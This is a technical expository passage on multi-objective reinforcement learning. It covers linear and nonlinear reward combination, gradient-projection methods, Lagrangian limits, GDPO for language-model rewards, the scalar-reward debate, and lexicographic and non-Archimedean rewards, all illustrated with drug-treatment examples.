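For example, let f be the product J₁J₂, and let the policy pick A with probability p and B otherwise. Average pain relief J₁ is p and average nausea relief J₂ is 1 − p, so pain relief has weight 1 − p and nausea relief has weight p. At p = 0.8, a dose of A gets a reward of 0.2 and a dose of B gets 0.8, so the update favours B. At p = 0.5, both get 0.5 and the policy stops changing. Fixed weights can't produce this result. If they give B a higher reward than A, p falls until it reaches 0, and if they are equal, p stays where it started.

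The agent has to estimate the averages before it can compute the weights, so errors in the estimates can bias the gradient. A critic trained on the weighted sum also becomes outdated each time the weights change. Predicting each component separately avoids this, because the algorithm can combine the predictions using the latest weights. Hayes and colleagues mention versions of PPO and A2C from 2020 that optimise a nonlinear measure of fairness across objectives.

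Q-learning is less suitable because it chooses the best action in each state separately. Suppose a hospital's patients are split equally between two wards, and the hospital wants the lower of its two averages to be as high as possible. Each ward should use whichever drug, A or B, the other does not, so studying one ward's patients alone can't determine the best drug for that ward.

### Scoring each episode

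REINFORCE can maximise E[u(G)] just by multiplying each episode's score by u(G). Q-learning again has a problem, because it relies on the Bellman equation, which sets an action's value equal to its reward plus the value of the best continuation. When u is nonlinear, the utility of past and future rewards together isn't the sum of their separate utilities.

An example of this is the earlier patient, who should get each of two drugs once, on Monday and Tuesday. If the utility u is the lower of the two totals, one dose of each drug gives (1, 1), with a utility of 1, while two doses of A give (2, 0), with a utility of 0. Either drug on Tuesday alone has a utility of 0, so an agent that sees only Tuesday's state and future rewards can't choose correctly.

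The equation holds again if the state records the rewards so far, and an ordinary algorithm can then learn from a single reward of u(G) at the end. With discounting, the state must also record the time step, which determines the weight of each later reward. These additions can make the state space much larger. If three objectives can each have ten different running totals, one original state becomes up to 1,000 states.

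Policy gradient methods avoid only part of this problem. The policy can act on the running total of rewards only if that total is part of its input. The usual practice of ignoring rewards received before an action also fails, because those rewards affect how much later ones add to utility. Expected Utility Policy Gradient, an algorithm from 2018, therefore applies the utility function to the accrued and future returns together.

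### Linear weights

Most applications combine the rewards into a fixed weighted sum. This leaves an ordinary problem with a single reward, so existing algorithms and their convergence proofs apply. But the weights are hard to choose. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual process as guessing, watching what the agent does, and guessing again, and they warn that doubling the weight on a power plant's output won't double the output. They also describe two studies of a clutch that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some policies that were better than those from the first.

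Designers can check a reward's weights before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information before answering a question. The reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer, plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in retrieving the right material. F1 and progress both range from 0 to 1, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always outscores one with an F1 of 0. Retrieval progress can still outweigh smaller differences in F1. An answer with an F1 of 0.8 and complete retrieval scores 1.05, while a perfect answer with no retrieval progress scores 1. To choose the weight, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* applied several values to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each value reversed the ranking of two answers or the sign of an advantage.

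GRPO can still magnify the retrieval bonus, as it magnified the partial reward for formatting. If every answer in a group has the same F1 score, standardisation cancels the factor of 0.25 and the bonus alone determines the update.

### Policies that take the weights as input

A user may not know the right weights in advance, or may change them later. One solution is to give the network the weights along with the state. During training, the algorithm draws random weights for each episode and uses them to compute the agent's reward. Afterwards the user can change the weights without retraining the network.

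This makes good use of data because the algorithm can score a single recorded step under many weights. A step with rewards of (1, 0) scores 0.9 under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.2 under weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Hayes and colleagues describe Multi-Objective Fitted Q-Iteration, a 2012 algorithm that learns values for all combinations of weights in one training run. It still combines the rewards linearly, though, so no choice of weights would make the policy choose drug C.

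### Steps that improve every objective

Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, avoids choosing weights in advance. At each step it considers every weighted average of the k gradients and uses the shortest one, d. Moving d slightly towards any gradient gᵢ can't make it shorter, which implies that

d · gᵢ ≥ |d|².

So unless d is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

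In the example with gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 1), the shortest average weights the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.7. This gives d = (0.2, 0.4), which raises pain relief and nausea relief each at a rate of 0.2. PCGrad, a method from 2020, instead removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the results. This gives (1, 1) + (0.2, 0.6) = (1.2, 1.6), which raises pain relief at a rate of 2 and nausea relief at a rate of 0.4.

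These methods don't determine how to trade one objective against another. If the policy chooses only between A and B, any gain in pain relief comes with an equal loss of nausea relief. The two gradients are then exact opposites, so d is zero for every value of p. A policy that starts by giving A to 80% of patients will therefore keep giving it to 80%.

The units still matter. If the designer measures pain relief in a unit a tenth the size, its gradient becomes ten times as long and d changes to about (0.20, 0.57). Pain relief then rises at a rate of only 0.04 in the original unit.

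In deep learning, the algorithm needs a backward pass for each objective and has to store the results, which takes a lot of computation and memory for a large network. It also estimates the gradients from samples, so a step that seems to help every objective may not actually do so. The extra work may not be worthwhile. In 2022, Vitaly Kurin and colleagues found that adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat such methods on common multi-task problems, including some in reinforcement learning.

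### Learning a set of policies

An engineer can also leave the trade-off to the user by training several policies and showing what each one achieves. The simplest way is to train once for each of many weights, but this wastes runs when many weights lead to the same policy. With weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the drug example takes eleven runs to find A and B.

Optimistic linear support uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next weight. It starts with the two extreme weights, which give A and B, and then tries a weight of 0.5, where A and B tie. Both score 0.5 at that weight and no policy scores higher, so the method can stop after three runs.

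Pareto Q-learning finds the whole set in one run. For each state and action, it stores every vector of returns that no other vector dominates, so it would keep drug C. These sets can become very large. Hayes and colleagues reported in 2021 that such methods mostly used lookup tables, and that attempts to extend them to deep networks were still at an early stage. Evolutionary algorithms also suit this problem because they already maintain a population of policies.

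### Limits and Lagrange multipliers

People sometimes find it easier to set a limit than a weight. Suppose the hospital wants as much pain relief as possible, provided that average nausea relief is at least 0.3. A Lagrangian method gives nausea relief a weight λ and maximises

J₁ + λ(J₂ − 0.3).

While the policy learns, the algorithm adjusts the weight,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.3 − J₂)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues used a method of this kind to train a language model to be helpful within a limit on harm.

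Here the best policy gives A to 70% of patients and B to the rest. At λ = 1, the two drugs earn the same reward. At any lower λ, the policy moves towards A until it breaks the limit and λ rises, and at any higher λ it moves towards B. Simple updates can therefore circle around the solution without settling. If they do settle, the final λ is the amount of pain relief lost for each additional unit of nausea relief, which is one unit here.

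If the hospital must give everyone the same drug, C is the best one within the limit, but no λ gives it the highest score. C scores higher than A only if λ is above 1.5, and higher than B only if λ is below about 0.67. For any given λ, the method is still a linear weighting. The limit also applies to the average, so individual patients can still exceed it.

### Normalising each reward separately

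Language-model training now often combines several rewards, and the usual practice is to add them and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that this discards information. Because GRPO ignores the scale of rewards, two answers with totals of 0 and 2 get the same advantages, −1 and 1, as two with totals of 0 and 1, even though a total of 2 means that an answer meets both goals. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group before adding:

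Aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢⱼ − mean(rᵢ)) / std(rᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ is reward i for answer j. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Before that step, totals of 0 and 1 give −1 and 1, and totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and 2.

The table shows a group of four answers, with one reward for being correct and one for being short.

| Correct | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
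|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO favours the correct answer because correct answers are rarer here than short ones. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives it a weight that depends on the group. Correctness counts about twice as much as length if one of 16 answers is correct and eight are short, but about half as much if eight are correct and 15 are short. The trade-off therefore changes from prompt to prompt, which a designer who chose equal weights may not have intended.

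Contrary to another claim by Liu and colleagues, GDPO with equal weights finds no differences between three answers that each earn exactly one of two rewards, with values of (1, 1, 0) for the first reward and (0, 0, 1) for the second. Each reward is one minus the other, so their standardised values cancel and every advantage is zero.

In the mathematics experiments, the models received one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

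| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across the three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point lead with Qwen3 is less than one problem.

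GDPO also did better than GRPO at training models to call software tools. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and GRPO 30.2%, and the share of outputs in the right format was 80.7% for GDPO and 76.3% for GRPO. But the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness had six times the range in GRPO's total. GDPO removes that difference. Some of its advantage may come from a better balance between the two rewards, which GRPO could also achieve with different weights. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO didn't help, and the resulting models never learned the format.

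Changing the weights had little effect in the mathematics task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues explain that models tend to maximise whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. They had more success with a conditional reward, which rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same reward, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of its answers overlong. The conditional reward is a nonlinear function of the two original rewards, so changing the function worked better here than adjusting linear weights.

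Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, in cases where a vision-language model scores the images on several criteria.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. They meant a scalar reward, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues replied that agents need vector rewards. The two sides disagree about what a scalar can express, what an agent can learn from it, and how easily people can adjust or control the result.

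Vamplew and colleagues' argument about expression points to policies that linear weights can't select, which is an objection to linear weights, not to scalar rewards. If each episode ends with a single reward equal to the patient's lower result, drug C earns 0.4 and every other treatment earns 0. Scalar rewards do fail to express some goals that concern averages, though. A hospital that wants both averages to be high may strictly prefer the coin toss to giving everyone A or everyone B. Under any scalar reward, the coin toss earns the average of what A and B earn, so it can't earn more than both. That preference violates independence, one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified as conditions for a scalar reward to represent a goal. Strict priorities, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention, violate another axiom, continuity. Someone who accepts all the axioms can therefore agree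 with Silver and colleagues on this point, but rejecting any of them is a reason to disagree. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping reward maximisation but also considering other ways to state goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

Silver and colleagues also argued that a solution to the general problem covers its special cases, including multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues counter that vector methods are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one component. Vector methods do accept more general input. However, an agent with vector rewards still has to choose an action, and if its choices satisfy the axioms, some scalar would lead to the same choices.

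The argument about learning draws on biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and Vamplew and colleagues argue that no single signal in the brain combines them at a fixed rate. But a scalar reward can also depend on the animal's state, so that food is worth more when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues also grant that evolution produced animals with many drives by selecting for reproductive fitness alone. If anything, this supports Silver and colleagues, though evolution took a very long time. An engineer who already knows the objectives has little reason to wait for an agent to develop them, and Vamplew and colleagues cite experiments in which splitting a sparse reward into parts sped up learning. They concede that such practical points don't refute a theoretical hypothesis.

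*Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post, gives an example of a single reward that would be hard to learn from. A young bird has to learn to sing and also decide how to spend its time. If better songs bring more reward, the bird gets the least reward for practising while it still sings badly, which is when it most needs to practise. Separate reward signals for the quality of the song and the choice of activity would avoid this problem.

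The case for vectors is stronger when goals change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on a single reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes expensive, the car has to learn again, because it received only the total and can't separate out the part that came from fuel. An agent that kept the components could switch to a policy it has already learned. This works only for objectives the designer thought to record.

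The same limitation weakens part of the safety argument. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that becomes intelligent by collecting round pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, and they would add objectives for safety and ethics. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum of pebbles and safety still maximises one number, and it will ignore any harm that the safety objective doesn't measure.

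Separate rewards make mistakes easier to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. With a scalar reward, its records might show only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With separate rewards, they might show that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

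## Infinite and lexicographic rewards

A doctor who won't accept any extra risk of death in exchange for comfort needs either an infinite penalty for death or two separate rewards, with comfort used only to break ties. Alexander argues that real-valued rewards can't express such goals. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as versatile as a human.

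### The Archimedean property

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding any positive real number to itself enough times gives a total larger than any number chosen in advance. For example, 100,001 steps of 0.01 add up to more than 1,000.

Outcomes such as "cured" can't be added, so Alexander generalises the Archimedean property to need only an order. For real numbers, he fixes a positive number r and calls x significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. If each number in an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … is significantly less than the next, then xᵢ is at least x₀ + ir, so the sequence eventually rises significantly above any real number y. He calls an ordered collection Archimedean if every such sequence of its members eventually rises significantly above any given member.

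Some collections aren't Archimedean. For example, running times that grow like n, n², n³ and so on are each significantly less than the next, but none grows faster than 2ⁿ.

A function f that gives each member of a collection a real number measures it accurately, in Alexander's sense, if there is a fixed r > 0 such that

x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

His Proposition 5 states that no function accurately measures a non-Archimedean collection. Suppose some function f did. Take a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each term is significantly less than the next, but no term is significantly greater than some member y of the collection. The numbers f(xᵢ) grow by at least r at each step, so one of them is at least f(y) + r. By definition, y is then significantly less than that xᵢ, which contradicts the choice of y.

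His medical example is a robotic surgeon that could carry out any of infinitely many bad procedures. Each is significantly worse than the one before, but all are significantly better than killing the patient. Real-valued penalties cannot measure these outcomes accurately.

He adds an example from logic for readers who doubt that medicine works like this. Adding an axiom to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, stating that those axioms are consistent gives a stronger theory, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Repeating the step gives an endless sequence of stronger theories. Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that all the theories in the sequence are consistent together is stronger than each of them. An agent rewarded for the strength of the theories it wrote would therefore need a non-Archimedean reward.

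Alexander thinks an AGI should easily understand and attempt such a task, even if it did badly. He accepts that the task is contrived, but replies that mathematicians also use contrived programs to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

### Two buttons

Alexander describes an environment in which a very large finite reward cannot replace an infinite one. It has two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives ω, the smallest infinite ordinal number, on its 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th presses and so on, and 0 otherwise. The next ω is always worth waiting for, however long the wait.

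Now suppose the designer replaces ω with 1,000,000.

| Blue presses so far | Further presses until the next payment | Blue's average over the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 977 |
| 524,288 | 524,288 | 1.91 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |

After the twentieth doubling, the wait is longer than a million presses, and pressing red is the better choice. Discounting makes the agent give up waiting much earlier. With γ = 0.99, a reward of a million received after 1,024 presses is worth about 34 now, while pressing red forever is worth 100. An infinite reward would still be infinite after the same discount.

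The designer could make the reward grow with the length of the wait. Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the right answer into the reward, which the designer can do only because the environment is so simple.

However, the example depends on unlimited time. If a run lasts at most N presses and there is no discounting, the red button can't give more than N in total, so a blue-button reward of N + 1 leads to the same choices as a reward of ω.

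### Order, risk and ability

There seems to be no published reply to Alexander's paper, so the objections that follow are not from the literature.

Alexander's definition of accurate measurement requires every significant step to be worth at least r. Without that requirement, the numbers 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … can represent his sequence in order, and 1 can represent the outcome above it. Alexander notes that any real-valued measure that respects the order must show diminishing returns like these, and that small measurement errors will eventually swamp the differences. His concern about precision is fair in practice, since the 1,000th and 1,001st numbers differ by only about a millionth, but real numbers can still represent the ranking.

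Those numbers may still imply the wrong attitude to risk. Suppose the surgeon's procedures have penalties of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on, and death has a penalty of 1. The hundredth procedure then has a penalty of 0.99, and to avoid it the surgeon would accept a 98% chance of killing the patient and a 2% chance of performing the mildest procedure. Raising the penalty for death to 1,000 lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.1%. Some finite penalty will suit any doctor who would accept some risk of death, however small, to avoid the hundredth procedure. A doctor who would accept none violates the continuity axiom. Showing this takes only three outcomes, such as cured, unchanged and dead, rather than an infinite sequence of procedures.

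The step from rewards to AGI is the weakest part of the argument, because Proposition 5 is about what a reward can measure and the conclusion is about what a trained agent can do. A model could learn mathematics from rewards of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, and then write a theory stronger than Peano arithmetic when someone asks for it. Alexander is right that an environment that gives infinite rewards falls outside the traditional framework, but he doesn't show that an agent trained inside the framework must be unable to attempt such tasks.

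### Numbers larger than every real number

Alexander suggests two solutions. One is to train on preferences, although many such methods fit real-valued rewards to the comparisons, which reintroduces the problem. The other is to take rewards from a larger number system, and he considers three such systems.

Formal Laurent series are the most practical. They are sums of powers of ε, with only finitely many negative powers, where ε is a positive number smaller than every positive real number, so 1/ε is infinite. To compare two series, we look at the lowest power of ε whose coefficients differ, so −1/ε + 500 is less than −1,000. A penalty of 1/ε for death would solve the surgeon's problem. But the series 1/ε, 1/ε², 1/ε³, … eventually exceed every Laurent series, so no Laurent series is greater than all of them. Alexander says that the strengths of mathematical theories require such a reward,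 and concludes that Laurent series probably aren't enough for AGI either.

The hyperreal numbers don't have this limitation, but their construction depends on a free ultrafilter. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, and also that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander expects hyperreals to be useful for proofs about agents, but probably never as actual rewards.

He prefers the surreal numbers, which John Conway discovered while studying games such as Go. They contain both of the other systems, and mathematicians can construct them in stages without an ultrafilter. He hesitates to call them practical, because a program would need sophisticated symbolic logic to handle all but the simplest. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) argues that surreal numbers can also represent degrees of belief coherently. An agent could then multiply an infinite reward of ω by an infinitesimal chance of 1/ω and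 get an expected reward of 1.

Engineers have had some success with Alpha Theory, a simplified relative of the hyperreals that adds an infinite number α and its inverse η to the real numbers. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) uses it for optimisation problems with strict priorities. In the conference abstract *Numerical Non-standard Calculus* (2023), Fiaschi credits Benci and Cococcioni with a fixed-length binary encoding that lets a computer store these numbers in truncated form. Alexander's view of hyperreals therefore looks a little too pessimistic. The abstract also lists deep reinforcement learning among the applications in which researchers have tested such numbers, but it gives no results, and no paper seems to report them.

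### Large finite weights

A finite weight can often do the work of an infinite one. Suppose J₁ is the objective with priority and J₂ the other, and the agent maximises WJ₁ + J₂. Let g be the smallest gap between two policies that differ on J₁, and let R be the range of J₂ from its lowest value to its highest. If

W > R/g,

any advantage in J₁ adds at least Wg to the score, which is more than J₂ can ever take away. When two policies tie on J₁, J₂ decides. With finitely many policies, g is above zero and such a W always exists.

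For example, if survival rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points and comfort runs from 0 to 10, then W must exceed 10/0.001 = 10,000.

| Treatment | Survival | Comfort | Score with W = 1,000 | Score with W = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 2 | 992 | 9,902.99 |
| B | 98.9% | 9 | 998 | 9,899.99 |
| C | 99.0% | 3 | 993 | 9,903.99 |

With the smaller weight, B wins because of its comfort. With the larger one, the order is C, A, B, as strict priority requires.

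An agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies, so no finite weight gets the whole ranking right. Strict priority ranks A above a policy that gives C to nearly everyone and B to one patient in a million, because A is very slightly safer, but the weighted sum ranks A below it. Both still rank C as the best policy, which is enough if training finds the optimum. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

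In practice the designer rarely knows g. An environment with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million deterministic policies. If all of them had different survival rates, at least two of those rates would be within about a millionth of each other, and the bound would require a weight of about 10 million.

Large weights also make differences in the second objective hard to detect, because they amplify the sampling noise from the first. With W at about 10,000 and survival at 99%, one patient's score has a standard deviation of about 995. A and C differ by one point of comfort, so estimating this difference to within a standard error of half a point takes about 8 million patients per treatment. If the agent recorded comfort separately, and comfort had a standard deviation of 2, it would need 32 patients per treatment. It would still have to check that survival was equal, but detecting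 a difference of 0.1 percentage points with the same confidence takes about 79,000 patients per treatment, a hundredth as many as the combined score requires. A policy gradient has the same difficulty, because it multiplies each score vector by the noisy total.

GRPO reduces the noise by standardising rewards, but that also cancels the weight. Suppose one treatment never kills and has a comfort of 2, another kills 1% of patients and has a comfort of 9, and the policy picks each half the time. About 96% of groups of eight contain no death. In nearly all of these, both treatments appear and the more comfortable one gets the higher advantages. When a patient does die, that patient's advantage can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. GRPO therefore shifts the policy towards the more dangerous treatment, whatever the weight.

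### Infinitesimals and gradient steps

With a reward of a + bε, the agent could keep safety and comfort apart and still have a single number. The expected return becomes J₁ + εJ₂, and its gradient is

∇J₁ + ε∇J₂.

Both gradients are lists of real numbers, and backpropagation can supply the scores needed to estimate each of them. But the network's parameters are also real, so the algorithm can't take a step that is infinitely larger along one gradient than along the other. If it drops the ε term, it ignores comfort altogether.

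Allowing infinitesimal parameters wouldn't help much. Suppose two treatments are equally safe, so that ∇J₁ is zero, and each step adds ε to the parameter that favours the more comfortable one. After a million steps, the parameter has risen by 1,000,000ε, which is smaller than every positive real number, so the policy has hardly changed. Multiplying each step by 1/ε would make it finite if ∇J₁ were known exactly, but an estimate of ∇J₁ from samples is almost never exactly zero, and multiplying that error by 1/ε would make the step infinite.

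Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2024) encountered this problem in supervised learning in *Informed Deep Hierarchical Classification*. Their network assigns each image a broad category and a narrower one, and minimizes the loss L₁ + ηL₂, where η is infinitesimal. They prove that once L₁ is at a local minimum, a real step along the gradient of L₂ improves the combined loss only if it leaves L₁ unchanged. They therefore project this gradient to remove the part that would affect L₁.

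PCGrad corrects both gradients in a similar way, but with a strict priority only the less important gradient changes. If safety has the gradient (3, −1) and comfort has (−1, 1), the comfort gradient becomes (0.2, 0.6). A small step in that direction raises comfort at a rate of 0.4 and leaves safety unchanged.

Fiaschi and Cococcioni build the projection into the network's structure, so ordinary backpropagation can train it and the finished network contains no infinitesimals. On three image datasets, it performed about as well as or better than a network designed for such categories, while using far fewer parameters. This result is encouraging for projection, but the labels came with the data, so the experiment doesn't test how well projection works with the noisier gradients of reinforcement learning.

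### Breaking ties with a tolerance

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two real-valued reward components are enough when a single outcome is worse than any gamble between safe ones. The first component is −1 for the unsafe outcome and 0 otherwise, so its average is minus the probability of that outcome. The second is an ordinary reward weighted by the probability that the agent stays safe. If a patient receives 2 points of comfort today and then has a 10% risk of dying, the comfort counts as 1.8.

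They also prove that, with discounting and finitely many states and actions, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. The agent can find it by comparing the vectors Q(s, a) lexicographically in each state. Constrained problems may have no such policy, so strict priorities are easier to handle than constraints in this respect.

A learning agent has only estimates of these values, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat values within a tolerance τ as tied. Their lexicographic Q-learning keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ for each reward and chooses an action in stages:

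1. Keep the actions whose Q₁ is within τ of the highest.
2. Among those, keep the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest remaining Q₂.
3. Continue through the other rewards, then pick any action that is left.

Suppose three treatments have estimated survival rates of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.950, and comfort scores of 3, 8 and 10. With a tolerance of 0.005 on survival, the agent discards the third treatment and picks the second, which is more comfortable than the first. If the tolerance is 0.001, it discards the second as well and picks the first.

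Each Qᵢ learns from the usual target, Rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′), but the maximum covers only the actions that remain after the earlier stages. The estimate of future comfort therefore excludes any comfort the agent could get only by giving up safety.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between two actions' values. As printed, the last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second reward would never matter. Presumably the smallest gap should be taken only over actions with unequal values. Even then, the designer has to know that gap to choose τ, just as they would to choose a large enough finite weight.

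For any larger tolerance, they show that the final policy loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the first reward. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.1. A small tolerance at each step can add up to a serious loss over a long episode.

Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient version uses Lagrange multipliers to improve the second objective while requiring the first to stay within τ of the best level reached so far. The designer therefore doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is achievable. The algorithm learns both objectives at once, with a slower learning rate for the second. Each update follows a weighted sum of the gradients, and the weights are finite numbers that change during training. They prove that the method finds a local or global lexicographic optimum under conditions where the underlying algorithm, such as PPO, finds an ordinary one.

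They compared these algorithms with three methods for constrained problems, running each ten times per environment.

- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole without moving its cart outside a safe region. All the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. The deep version of lexicographic Q-learning earned the most reward among the safer methods, roughly matching agents that ignored safety.
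- In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. Lexicographic Q-learning was the safest method but earned no reward. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO earned the most reward and were less safe.
- In Intersection, the agent steers a car through dense traffic. Every method had about as many collisions as a random driver, though all of them learned to reach the destination more often.

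Under a strict priority, the safest policy is best even if it earns nothing, so the GridNav result isn't necessarily a failure. A designer who would prefer the policies that took a little more risk and reached the goal doesn't have a strict priority. Skalse and colleagues say that in Intersection their algorithms "fail gracefully" by improving the second objective when the first is too hard. But a designer who put avoiding collisions above everything else might prefer a car that stayed where it was.

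### Thresholds

A tolerance is how far an objective may fall below its best achievable value, while a threshold is a value that counts as good enough. In the example given by Tercan and Prabhu (2024) in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, a traveller with a tolerance will accept a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest, while one with a threshold needs to arrive within 30 minutes. An agent using a threshold treats all values above it as equal and moves on to the next objective.

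Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which dates from 1998, applies this rule in each state. Researchers already knew that it can fail when the agent collects rewards for the first objective along the way, because it doesn't count rewards the agent has already received. Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, in a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares.

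Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the threshold is 1 and γ is 0.9. Only a move into the goal is worth 1. A move that leaves the agent one step short is worth 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the agent considers only the first objective, reaching the goal, and takes the shortest route, which goes through the bad squares. Without discounting, every move after which the agent can still reach the goal is worth 1. The agent then considers only how to avoid the bad squares, and it can do that forever without going to the goal.

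Tercan and Prabhu explain that the Bellman equation fails with thresholds, as it does for other nonlinear functions of the return. Shakerinava and colleagues compare values exactly, so this doesn't contradict their result.

Their alternative is a version of REINFORCE that estimates one gradient per objective. At each update, it finds the most important objective still below its threshold and projects that objective's gradient so that the step doesn't oppose the gradient of any more important objective. Projection alone isn't quite safe, because a step of finite size can still lower a more important objective. For example, if that objective is J₁ = −x² − y² and the agent is at (1, 0), the slope in the y direction is zero, but moving 0.1 in that direction lowers J₁ from −1 to −1.01. The algorithm therefore tilts the step slightly towards the gradients of the more important objectives, by an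 angle the designer chooses.

In a maze where the first objective was to avoid bad squares, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where the first objective was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. This is progress, because thresholded Q-learning fails on both kinds of problem, but the mazes are tiny and most runs on the second one failed. On a task with six objectives, in which the agent chooses a path through a tree to a particular fruit, the method succeeded only with the right tilt, while plain projection and thresholded Q-learning failed.

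Noise in the gradients may explain some of the failed runs. Tercan and Prabhu suspect that their method is sensitive to it, and suggest combining projection with a critic. In *LPPG-RL* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues later developed a projection method that works with any policy-gradient algorithm for continuous problems. It uses a faster way to compute the projection and adds an exploration technique to keep the gradient from vanishing.

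## Training on selected or described examples

Projection keeps safety and comfort separate, but each gradient still contains a numerical return. An engineer can leave returns out of the gradient by training the policy to minimize an ordinary prediction loss, −log π(a | s), which makes a recorded action more likely. The engineer can then use feedback to choose which actions the policy imitates, or include the feedback in the network's input.

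### Keeping the best attempts

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, draws a batch of candidate solutions from a probability distribution, keeps the best tenth or so, fits the distribution to those, and repeats. Similarly, expert iteration, from 2017, trains a game-playing network to imitate moves found by a slow search, which are better than the ones the network would pick on its own.

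With language models, this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the model trains on 2,048 of these selected answers before the next round. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained the early versions of its chat model this way and later added PPO. Only the largest model generated answers, and the smaller ones trained on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses the method between two stages of reinforcement learning, sampling four attempts per question and keeping only those that reach a minimum reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

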